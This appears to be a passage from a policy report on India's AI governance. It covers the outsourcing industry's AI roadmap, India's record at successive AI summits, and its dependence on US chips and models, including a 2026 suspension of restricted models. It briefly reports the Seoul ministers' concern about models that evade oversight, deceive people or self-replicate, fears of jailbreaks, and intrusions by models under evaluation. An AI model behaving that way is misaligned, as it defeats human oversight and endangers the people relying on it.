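Officials and government advisers made up most of the committee, and no member was listed as affiliated with an outsourcing company. Given her career, Ghosh would have given Nasscom's views at least a sympathetic hearing, but she was one of eleven members. She also knew more about the industry than most officials could, which is both a good reason to appoint her and a reason for concern. Adding a member who represented workers or consumers would have better protected the committee against a one-sided view.

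The government may not have needed much persuading. Mohanty wrote in his 2025 paper on self-regulation that the government strongly supported the idea because it suited its plans for AI-driven economic growth.

### NITI Aayog's plan to sell AI agents

Ghosh's later project was NITI Aayog's February 2026 roadmap, which recommends that outsourcing companies sell AI even though it threatens them. The industry had much more influence over this document than over the guidelines. Four of the nine people on its expert council ran technology companies: Tech Mahindra, Persistent, Genpact and the car software maker KPIT. The others were a Nasscom executive, a McKinsey partner, a Goldman Sachs executive, Ghosh and another NITI Aayog official.

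The roadmap sets a target of $750–850 billion in annual revenue by 2035, about three times the 2024 figure. NITI Aayog expects the industry to fall well short of this on its current course:

| Part of the calculation | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | about 265 |
| Growth in existing business by 2035 | 150–180 |
| Revenue from new kinds of business by 2035 | 100–120 |
| Expected revenue in 2035 | 500–580 |
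| Shortfall | 250–300 |
| Target for 2035 | 750–850 |

The target comes from the government's ambitions for the whole economy, not from a forecast of what clients will buy. NITI Aayog wants the industry's revenue to equal 7–8% of GDP, roughly its current share. The $750–850 billion target therefore assumes an economy of almost $11 trillion in 2035, up from about $3.9 trillion in 2024. If the economy grows more slowly, the industry could keep its share and still miss the target.

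NITI Aayog's estimate of the shortfall also looks optimistic, because it assumes revenue from new kinds of business. Without that revenue, the gap would be $350–420 billion. The estimate also assumes that existing business will grow 4–5% a year, faster than TCS, Infosys, HCLTech or Wipro grew in late 2026. At 2% a year, existing business would add about $65 billion by 2035, less than half of what NITI Aayog expects.

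AI agents are the largest of the new businesses, with projected revenue of $40–50 billion. In NITI Aayog's breakdown, $15–20 billion would come from companies turning services into software products, such as an agent that manages marketing campaigns for medium-sized businesses. The other $25–30 billion would come from supplying "AI Agent workforces" to do jobs that clients now give to their own employees, such as finding particular clauses in legal contracts.

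AI could open a much larger market to the IT companies. Companies around the world spend about $1.3 trillion a year on technology services, but NITI Aayog estimates that they spend $8 trillion on core operations that AI could help to automate. An outsourcing company that loses half its income from maintaining an insurer's software could try to win the much larger budget for handling the insurer's claims. Much of the job loss would then fall on the insurer's employees in Ohio or Manchester rather than on engineers in Bengaluru.

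Indian companies would face strong competition for that work, because the insurer could buy agents directly from an AI developer or build them itself. NITI Aayog's own projection is fairly modest, since $40–50 billion would be only 5–6% of the 2035 target.

### Why resellers want access

NITI Aayog also advises the companies to form "frontier-AI partnerships" and to run joint projects with start-ups, research institutions and the largest cloud providers. Such partnerships make sense for an industry that sells AI services but does not build frontier models, and they give it a commercial interest in who can use those models.

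Outsourcing companies such as Infosys have reason to oppose limits on access to new AI models, even when the developer has a good safety reason for them. If a developer released a powerful model only to selected American organisations, Accenture might be able to offer a bank something that Infosys could not, and Infosys could lose the contract even if its engineers were better. Wide access also helps Infosys negotiate, because it can move a client to another developer's model if the current one raises its prices.

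The industry has much less reason to oppose safety testing that delays a model for everyone. If Accenture and Infosys both wait six months for a new coding model, neither gains an advantage, and both can charge the old prices for longer. The industry's commercial interest is mainly in equal access, which is compatible with fairly strict rules on frontier developers. Strict rules would become a problem if American companies could use a model during the testing period but Indian companies could not.

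### What happens to the jobs

B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the roadmap's foreword that the challenge was "not one of displacement, but of transition". He expects companies to retrain people and move them to new work, with help from a national programme for AI skills.

That outcome is possible, but the roadmap's own numbers show how much extra work it would require. Suppose the 70% efficiency gain that NITI Aayog urges on companies means that the same work takes 70% less labour, and that prices stay the same. The industry would then need the following share of its 2024 workforce in 2035:

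- If it reached the full target, revenue would be 2.8–3.2 times the 2024 level, and the industry would need 85–96% of the workforce.
- If it reached only the revenue that NITI Aayog expects, revenue would be 1.9–2.2 times the 2024 level, and the industry would need 57–66% of the workforce.

Lower prices would improve these figures, because the industry would have to do more work to earn each dollar. If prices fell by a third, the expected revenue would require 85–98% of the 2024 workforce. Employment could therefore hold up fairly well if cheaper services led clients to order far more of them. But that demand may not materialise, and retraining programmes can't create it. Even if total employment stayed stable, there could be large job losses among graduates and people whose skills no longer matched the work.

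The DPIIT committee took job losses more seriously when it discussed copyright. Its working paper cites research that found a 20% fall in coding jobs and a 30% fall in writing jobs after the launch of ChatGPT. The research covered freelancers on an online marketplace, so the figures do not apply to permanent employees at TCS. The committee used them to argue that AI competes with the people whose work it was trained on, and it proposed royalties for copyright owners. A programmer whose employer owns the copyright in their code would not receive these royalties directly.

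### Critics of the industry's position

Digital-rights groups wanted stronger protections for people affected by AI. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, asked the government to base its policy on human rights. The group's comments on the draft guidelines dealt largely with generative AI, biased training and transparency. It recommended that India learn from the European rule requiring companies to disclose deepfakes.

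Such groups had some access to officials. Access Now, an international organisation, attended a MeitY discussion on AI safety in October 2024 before it commented on the draft (Access Now, 2025). The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, called the draft a welcome step and hoped for more public consultation.

The critics made some progress when the government later adopted binding rules on deepfakes, a harm that voters could see. Such rules do not address most frontier risks.

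Some people outside the industry were closer to its view. The Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025) argued that "advanced machine learning" was a more accurate term than AI, and that many concerns people attribute to AI apply to digital technology more generally. This is a good reason to apply existing laws against fraud or discrimination to AI. The argument is less persuasive for a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, because earlier software could not do that nearly as well.

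Ravindran's challenge is the most awkward for Nasscom because he chaired the committee whose guidelines it praised. In 2026 he called for adding independent checks to a system that Nasscom had praised for relying on voluntary measures. His proposal for tiered access could also hurt outsourcing companies if it put them in a lower tier than their foreign rivals.

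## What has India done at the international AI summits?

India signed strong statements about severe AI risk as a guest at the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024. It then co-chaired the Paris summit of 2025 and hosted the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The statements from those two summits contain far less about such risks. None of the four summits' statements is binding, but the later ones are better evidence of India's own priorities because a host has more influence over the agenda than a guest, who mostly decides whether to sign.

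### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government held the first summit in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. India was one of 28 countries that joined the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to study the risks together and develop policies based on them.

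India sent Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister who defended the short-lived permission rule four months later. He told the summit that governments had let innovation "get ahead of regulation" on social media, which led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, and that he did not want AI to go the same way (ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability*, 2023). Back in India, he said the government had "always argued that innovation must not get ahead of regulation", and he expected a global framework on AI risks to follow in Korea the next year (Morung Express' *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*).

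"Always" was an exaggeration, since Vaishnaw had told parliament seven months earlier that the government did not intend to regulate AI's growth. Chandrasekhar also took his examples from social media, not frontier models, although he was due to join a session on the misuse of frontier AI, including its implications for biosecurity. His speech is better evidence that India wanted platforms to be held accountable for harm to users than that it feared a catastrophe.

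Job losses hardly came up at Bletchley. The signatories listed employment among the areas where AI was already in use, but did not mention that it might replace workers.

India was not part of a second agreement at Bletchley, on government testing of new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI developers as participants. It is unclear whether India declined to join or Britain never asked. Most of the ten countries were close American allies, and China was not on the list either.

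### Seoul, 2024

The same ten countries and the European Union signed two leaders' texts in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and India was again missing from both. One was a general declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The other, published by the UK government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), laid the groundwork for a network of national AI safety institutes.

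The next day, however, India joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This is the most detailed text on frontier risk that India has signed at any of the summits. The ministers recognised two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous:

- **Help with weapons:** the model could meaningfully assist terrorists or other non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons.
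- **Evading human oversight:** the model could get around its safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards. For example, a model might cross a threshold if it could guide an untrained person through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

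Some of these intentions, such as promoting outside evaluations of models built on a country's territory, applied only to countries with frontier developers. But the ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that were "commercially or publicly available" in their countries. This applied to India, where millions of people were already using such models. India's own guidelines, published eighteen months later, covered loss of control but left out chemical and biological weapons, which were part of what the government had signed in Seoul.

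On jobs, the ministers supported retraining and hoped that AI would raise productivity and "reduce the burden on employees". They did not discuss what would happen to employees whose jobs consist entirely of work that AI could take over.

### Paris, 2025

Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 with French President Emmanuel Macron. In his opening address, published by India's Prime Minister's Office, he called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust. He said governance also meant promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to computing power, data, talent and money. He named cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as the dangers countries should address.

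Modi called job losses "AI's most feared disruption" but argued that technology had historically changed the nature of work without making it disappear, and he recommended retraining. History supports this for whole economies over long periods. It is less reassuring for a particular industry or country, because the new jobs may go to different people in different places. For example, if an American insurer replaces an Indian outsourcing firm with AI, the new work of supervising the AI could be in the United States.

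He dealt with the most extreme risk in two sentences. He said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to "our collective future". This expresses confidence more than it answers the worry, which is that humans might lose control of that future. Nine months earlier, his government had agreed in Seoul that a model might evade human oversight.

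India signed the Paris statement with 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission (full text in Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul, and stated that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". But the only specific AI risk they committed to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. The statement omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The signatories went further than before on jobs by supporting a network of observatories to study how AI affects the labour market.

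The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement (Business Standard, 2025). *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), explains their reasons. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The American vice president had criticised Europe's regulation as excessive and wanted more discussion of AI's opportunities. Modi announced in Paris that India would host the next summit (Prime Minister's Office of India, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, 2025). India therefore had a year to produce a statement that both countries would sign.

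### What India wanted from New Delhi

Two months before the New Delhi summit, Krishnan explained to an American audience why it was called the AI Impact Summit. He said India had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and focus on what AI could do for human development, according to the transcript in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). He called the Seoul meeting "the Innovation Summit", although safety came first among its three priorities.

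The interviewer asked why Indians were so optimistic about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. Krishnan replied that earlier technologies had replaced manual labour, while AI was likely to replace office work, which makes up a much smaller share of jobs in India than in Western countries. India therefore saw AI as "less of a threat and more of an opportunity".

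This is the clearest official explanation of why India worries less about AI's effect on jobs than one might expect given its outsourcing industry. The arithmetic is sound, since the industry employs only a small share of Indian workers. But the jobs at risk are among those Indian graduates have most often hoped to get.

The government acknowledged severe risks in Vaishnaw's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but did not make them part of the summit's main business.

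The summit took place from 16 to 21 February 2026. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 people, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. The leaders of the United States and China did not attend, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), though for China the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year. The summit was also a trade fair, with more than $200 billion in investment announced.

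### The New Delhi Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the Declaration with its final list of endorsers. It has seven themes, which India called chakras. Each theme comes with at least one voluntary product, such as a set of principles or an online platform:

| Theme | What the endorsers supported | Voluntary product |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to the resources needed to build and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
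| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI applications, including open-source ones | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful projects |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and good practices |
| Science | Fewer barriers to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
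| Access for social empowerment | Cooperation to bring AI to all sections of society | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | AI literacy, vocational training and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems that use less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The endorsers committed to very little. They mostly "recognize" goals and "take note of" products, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The section on human capital covers retraining for "a future AI driven economy" but does not mention possible job losses. That is a striking omission from a summit in India, and a step back from the Paris summit, where countries had at least wanted to measure AI's effect on work.

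The passage on security is two short paragraphs long. The endorsers consider it important to understand "the potential security aspects". They also recognise the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They give no examples of what could go wrong.

Security often means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm that the system itself causes. A company could protect a model perfectly against hackers, and the model could still help a customer design a dangerous virus.

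However, governments had also begun using "security" for some of the worst risks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and such institutes still tested models for cyber and biological dangers. The Declaration's omission of the word "safety" therefore matters less than its lack of safety content. The Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "harm" either.

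India did not cut this language at the last minute. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials received on 10 February, already had the same passage on security. Some preparatory work had used stronger terms. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", whereas the Declaration has "Secure and Trusted AI" and a "Trusted AI Commons". It is unclear who asked for the change, but it would have suited the American government, which had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025.

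### Why the number of endorsers kept rising

The number of endorsements rose from 88 to 91 and then 92 because more countries endorsed the Declaration after the summit ended. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the European Union. Adding the other organisation, the United Nations agricultural development fund IFAD, gives the total of 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

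The foreign ministry's final list has 90 countries and the same two organisations, for a total of 92. Singh and colleagues give the figure as 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

### New Delhi compared with Bletchley

India signed both declarations, and the differences on severe risk are large:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
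| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None mentioned |
| Sources of danger | Deliberate misuse, and problems in keeping AI aligned with what people intend | "potential security aspects" |
| Areas of concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | None mentioned |
| Need to understand the danger | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |
| Developers' role | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
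| Governments' role | Policies based on risk, tools for safety testing and public expertise | "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| Joint work | A research network on frontier AI safety | A voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |

The change in the developers' role matters most in practice. At Bletchley, governments singled out the companies that build unusually powerful AI and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Although this was not enforceable, an Indian official could have cited it when asking an American developer for test results. The New Delhi text contains no comparable passage.

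The two texts do not contradict each other, and no country at the New Delhi summit withdrew from the earlier one. India could still cite what it signed at Bletchley and Seoul. But the New Delhi endorsers did not mention either summit by name, although the Paris signatories had praised both.

### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI developers. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian start-up Sarvam AI. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also lists Google, Microsoft and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. None of these ten signatories is an outsourcing company or a Chinese developer.

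Under the first commitment, a company analyses how people use its AI systems and publishes anonymous, aggregated results. For example, OpenAI might report what share of its business customers' requests involve writing or fixing software. This is meant to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

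This could be useful to India, but only if it covers the United States and Europe, where most of the clients who might replace Infosys or Wipro with AI are based. Data about Indian users would reveal little about the threat to outsourcing. Even good data on those foreign clients would show which tasks they give to AI, but not whether they cancelled contracts as a result. The AI companies also decide what to publish, and they have a reason to emphasise productivity over job losses.

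The second commitment asks companies to improve how they test models in languages and cultures that are poorly represented in AI. This matters in India, which has hundreds of languages. A health chatbot that gives sound advice in English might give dangerous advice in Santali, and an English-speaking developer might never notice. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), four civil society researchers called the commitment the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy.

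The commitment might also reduce frontier risk. A model that refuses to help with a weapon when asked in English may be more likely to help in a language its developer has tested less. Any benefit depends on what companies test. Checking that a model answers exam questions correctly in Tamil would satisfy the commitment's description but would not show whether the model's safeguards work in Tamil.

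*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, calls the two promises "safety commitments", which overstates them because neither requires a company to test for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold or report an accident. Sixteen companies had already made Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the New Delhi commitments did not replace them.

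### Did the summit push safety aside?

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was one of several critics of the official outcome. He told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The texts support him almost completely. The Declaration does not mention loss of control or child safety, and it covers national security at most as one of the unspecified "security aspects". The omission was deliberate, since Krishnan had said openly in December that India was moving the emphasis away from safety.

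Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw generic promises that suited the AI industry. "Generic" is fair, but "promises" may be too strong, since the endorsers hardly promised anything. The security passage also suits AI companies, because it recommends industry-led measures and omits the special responsibility that the Bletchley Declaration placed on them. This does not prove that companies wrote or influenced the passage, since the Indian government had preferred voluntary measures in its own guidelines three months earlier and the American government opposed anything stronger.

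Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, was more positive. He told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. But the companies could keep both New Delhi commitments without bringing such an agreement any closer, because the commitments do not address the dangers it would have to cover.

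Singh and colleagues defend the summit, arguing that it attracted by far the most endorsers in the series, including the United States, China and Russia, and showed that a country in the Global South could set the terms of a major discussion about technology. They have some stake in this, since Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups and contributed to its Global AI Impact Commons.

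Their claim about numbers is correct. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 39 had not signed in Paris. Most of these were poorer or smaller countries, such as Nepal, Mozambique and Bolivia, that had played little part in the earlier summits. They may have come because India offered to discuss access to AI. But the comparison with Bletchley is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 countries signed there because few were invited, and every country represented did sign.

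It is harder to argue that the development agenda won over the great powers. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which was about catastrophic harm. The Paris statement put much more emphasis on inclusion and sustainable development, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The main change from Paris to New Delhi was that India left out the Paris signatories' support for coordination in international governance, human rights and a United Nations dialogue on AI.

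The American government's behaviour in New Delhi fits this explanation. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech, but his government still endorsed the Declaration because nothing in it pointed towards such oversight. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. It had refused to sign in Paris partly because the text did too little on global governance and national security, yet the Declaration did even less on governance and mentioned security only vaguely. Britain may have wanted to avoid another public refusal.

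India did not have to choose between safety and development. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophe and also supported help for developing countries, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement had separate sections on safety and inclusivity. By 2026, the obstacle to a stronger text was probably the United States, and India preferred to secure an American signature rather than risk a refusal. That was a reasonable choice for a host that wanted to bring everyone back together after the Paris summit, but it means the long list of endorsers is weak evidence of agreement about risk.

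The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the more specific text, also received much less support. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, although it too was voluntary and dealt with access, the summit's most popular theme.

### After the summit

The new platforms will be of little use without money and staff. The Global AI Impact Commons describes AI projects in a standard format, with their results and what another country would need to copy them. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. Its developers were testing it in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues warned in April 2026 that the collection could become an unreliable archive without a permanent institution to maintain it. They also suggested adding failed projects, which would make the collection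 more useful to a health ministry deciding what to buy.

It is difficult to judge the commitment on usage data by counting publications, because some companies published such data before they signed. Anthropic, for example, had been releasing reports on how people use Claude since early 2025. A better test is whether companies that used to publish little now publish more, and whether officials can compare figures across companies. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* argues for standardised monitoring of this kind. The organisation, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, welcomed the summit's emphasis on real-world data.

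Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In July 2026, Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that AI governance should put people at the centre (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). In August, the Swiss government set out its broad plans for the summit (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026)).

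India has stayed involved. After talks with Modi in New Delhi in October, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for Geneva and supported fair access to AI's benefits (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*, 2026). Around the start of December, the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser helped organise an official preparatory meeting in Bengaluru. Its main subjects were AI governance, data sharing, energy use in data centres and access to computing power (Prokerala, *India, Switzerland explore partnership on trustworthy AI infrastructure*, 2026). An Indian official also promoted the techno-legal approach.

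This agenda is close to the one India pursued in February, even though CERT-In had since disclosed the intrusions by AI models under evaluation. A meeting about infrastructure was not the obvious place to raise the intrusions. The Geneva summit will be the first in the series since that disclosure, and India could use it to ask for the kind of testing it left out of its own declaration.

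## How does dependence on foreign AI limit India's choices?

India is free to regulate AI in its own market, but it has little say over whether it can get the chips and models it needs. American companies supply most of the best chips and models, and American customers buy most of India's technology services exports. In June 2026, a US government order cut off access to two of the most capable models without warning. Indians then debated whether to move closer to the United States or rely on it less.

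### Chips and computing power

Companies train and run AI models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia and other American companies design the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Tata is building a factory in Gujarat for older types of chip, which suit cars and appliances better than frontier AI.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before it took effect. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) described the June 2026 order as extending American controls from chips to models.

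By then the IndiaAI Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs available, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Private cloud companies supply them, and the government subsidises the price for Indian start-ups and researchers. For comparison, the American developer xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at a single site in 2025.

India's supply is still large enough to train a good model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of V3, a model it released in December 2024. If India could put 38,000 similar GPUs on one job, the run would take about three days:

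2,800,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 74 hours.

In practice, the GPUs are of different types, in different places, and shared among many users. The calculation also leaves out the experiments before a final training run, and V3 is now well behind the frontier. But the calculation suggests that India could train a strong model with the chips it has if it concentrated them, even though it could not keep up with companies that have many times as many chips.

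### Foreign data centres

American companies plan to spend far more on computing infrastructure in India than the Indian government does. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) gives the companies' totals:

| Spender | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.3 billion | 5 years | $0.3 billion |
| Google, for an AI hub | $15 billion | 5 years | $3 billion |
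| Microsoft, for cloud and AI infrastructure | $17.5 billion | 4 years | $4.4 billion |
| Amazon, for its whole Indian business | $35 billion | to 2030 | about $7 billion |

Amazon's total includes its online shop and deliveries, so only part of it is for AI. Google's hub will be in the port city of Visakhapatnam, and the company has promised more undersea cables to India.

In her February 2026 budget, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from Indian data centres. For example, if an American cloud company ran a French retailer's AI system in a data centre in Visakhapatnam, India would not tax the cloud company's profit on that contract. Sales to Indian customers would go through an Indian reseller and remain taxable.

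Local data centres bring in investment and make it easier for India to enforce its data laws, but they do not guarantee access to the models that run in them. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, it did so for all customers, so hosting them in Mumbai would not have preserved access. According to Kumar, the Indian government wants more local data centres in the next phase of the IndiaAI Mission. These would protect Indian users from a cutoff only if they ran models that nobody abroad could withdraw.

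### Indian models

The best-known Indian developer is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. In February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Sarvam said this model beat DeepSeek's R1 on most benchmarks. R1 was a year old by then, so by Sarvam's own comparison India had reached the level of a leading Chinese developer a year earlier. This is weak evidence of the exact gap, because developers choose which benchmarks to publish and the most advanced models have improved a lot since February.

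BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, presented a smaller model with 17 billion parameters at about the same time. Both developers focus on Indian languages. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, describes how companies such as Karya recruit freelancers to record speech in local dialects. Others transcribe the recordings and pass them to groups including Sarvam and the government's translation platform, BHASHINI.

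This is a sensible use of a small budget. A model that can explain a crop insurance form in Odia might help millions of people without being the most capable in the world. But it would be a poor substitute for a frontier model at finding flaws in a bank's software or rewriting an insurer's old systems, which is what CERT-In and the outsourcing companies want foreign models for.

### American customers

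Exports bring in 78% of the technology industry's revenue, and almost 60% of services exports go to the United States, so American customers provide nearly half of the industry's revenue. If they cut their spending by 10%, the industry would lose almost 5% of its revenue, more than the 3–4% that Nomura expected Indian IT companies to lose to AI deflation in FY27.

The American government could cause such a loss through policies unrelated to AI. In September 2025 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, proposed a 25% tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work. NITI Aayog also lists tighter visa rules, higher visa costs and possible barriers to cross-border services among the industry's risks. It calls technology a "core bargaining asset" in trade.

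When India regulates AI companies, it therefore has to consider the American government's reaction as well as theirs. If India imposed a requirement that OpenAI or Google disliked, the American government could retaliate against TCS and Infosys, which had nothing to do with the rule. In 2025 India gave way on a related subject, abolishing a 6% tax on payments to foreign companies for online advertising while it was trying to avoid American tariffs.

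### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that tries to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and models. It began in December 2025, and India joined at the New Delhi summit two months later. The founding declaration, which appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is mostly about intentions. Members agree to:

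- work together on supply chains, including those for chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models"
- reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers
- coordinate against unfair trade, such as selling goods below cost
- cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure
- "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

The promise of access is the most valuable one for India, but it commits members only to "endeavor", so none of them has to sell chips or models to another.

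India's clearest early gain from joining Pax Silica was diplomatic. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) linked India's entry to better relations with the United States after disputes over trade and energy. Membership did not protect India in June, when the American order applied to all foreign nationals, including those of other Pax Silica members.

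It did give Indian officials a place to complain. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington later that month, they raised the danger of sudden restrictions. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had told them access "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). His wording was cautious, and the promise seems to have been spoken. The promise covers only technology that India already has, so it would not oblige the United States to let CERT-In use a new model.

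On 15 November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The countries plan to set up working groups. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology.

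In a separate joint statement that has more to do with regulation, India and the United States "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes that advance technological innovation and promote investment", and say they want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear". Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces the text. In a similar but milder statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), a larger group of countries only "support" such policies.

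India could still require safety tests under the pledge, since both governments also want AI to be "secure and trusted". But an American company that opposed a testing rule could cite the pledge, and Indian officials would have to explain why the rule was consistent with it.

### Access to restricted models

Anthropic's most capable models of 2026 provide the best evidence of what dependence means in practice. Anthropic held some of them back itself, and the American government then restricted them further:

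| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selects |
| June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to India | The selected group, now with a few Indian organisations |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, because Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
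| Late June | The US government allows a partial release of Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 after the US government lifts its controls | The public for Fable 5, approved organisations for Mythos 5 |
| Early November | Indian officials confirm that CERT-In has access to Mythos | CERT-In, in addition to the approved organisations |

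Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The American government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order to suspend access had arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which someone used Fable to find a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

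Anthropic's older models stayed available, so Indian customers lost access only to the newest ones, for less than three weeks. The partial release was worse for India than the original shutdown, because for several days American organisations had a powerful tool that foreign ones lacked. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations in July, although Anthropic was working with the American government to widen access, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

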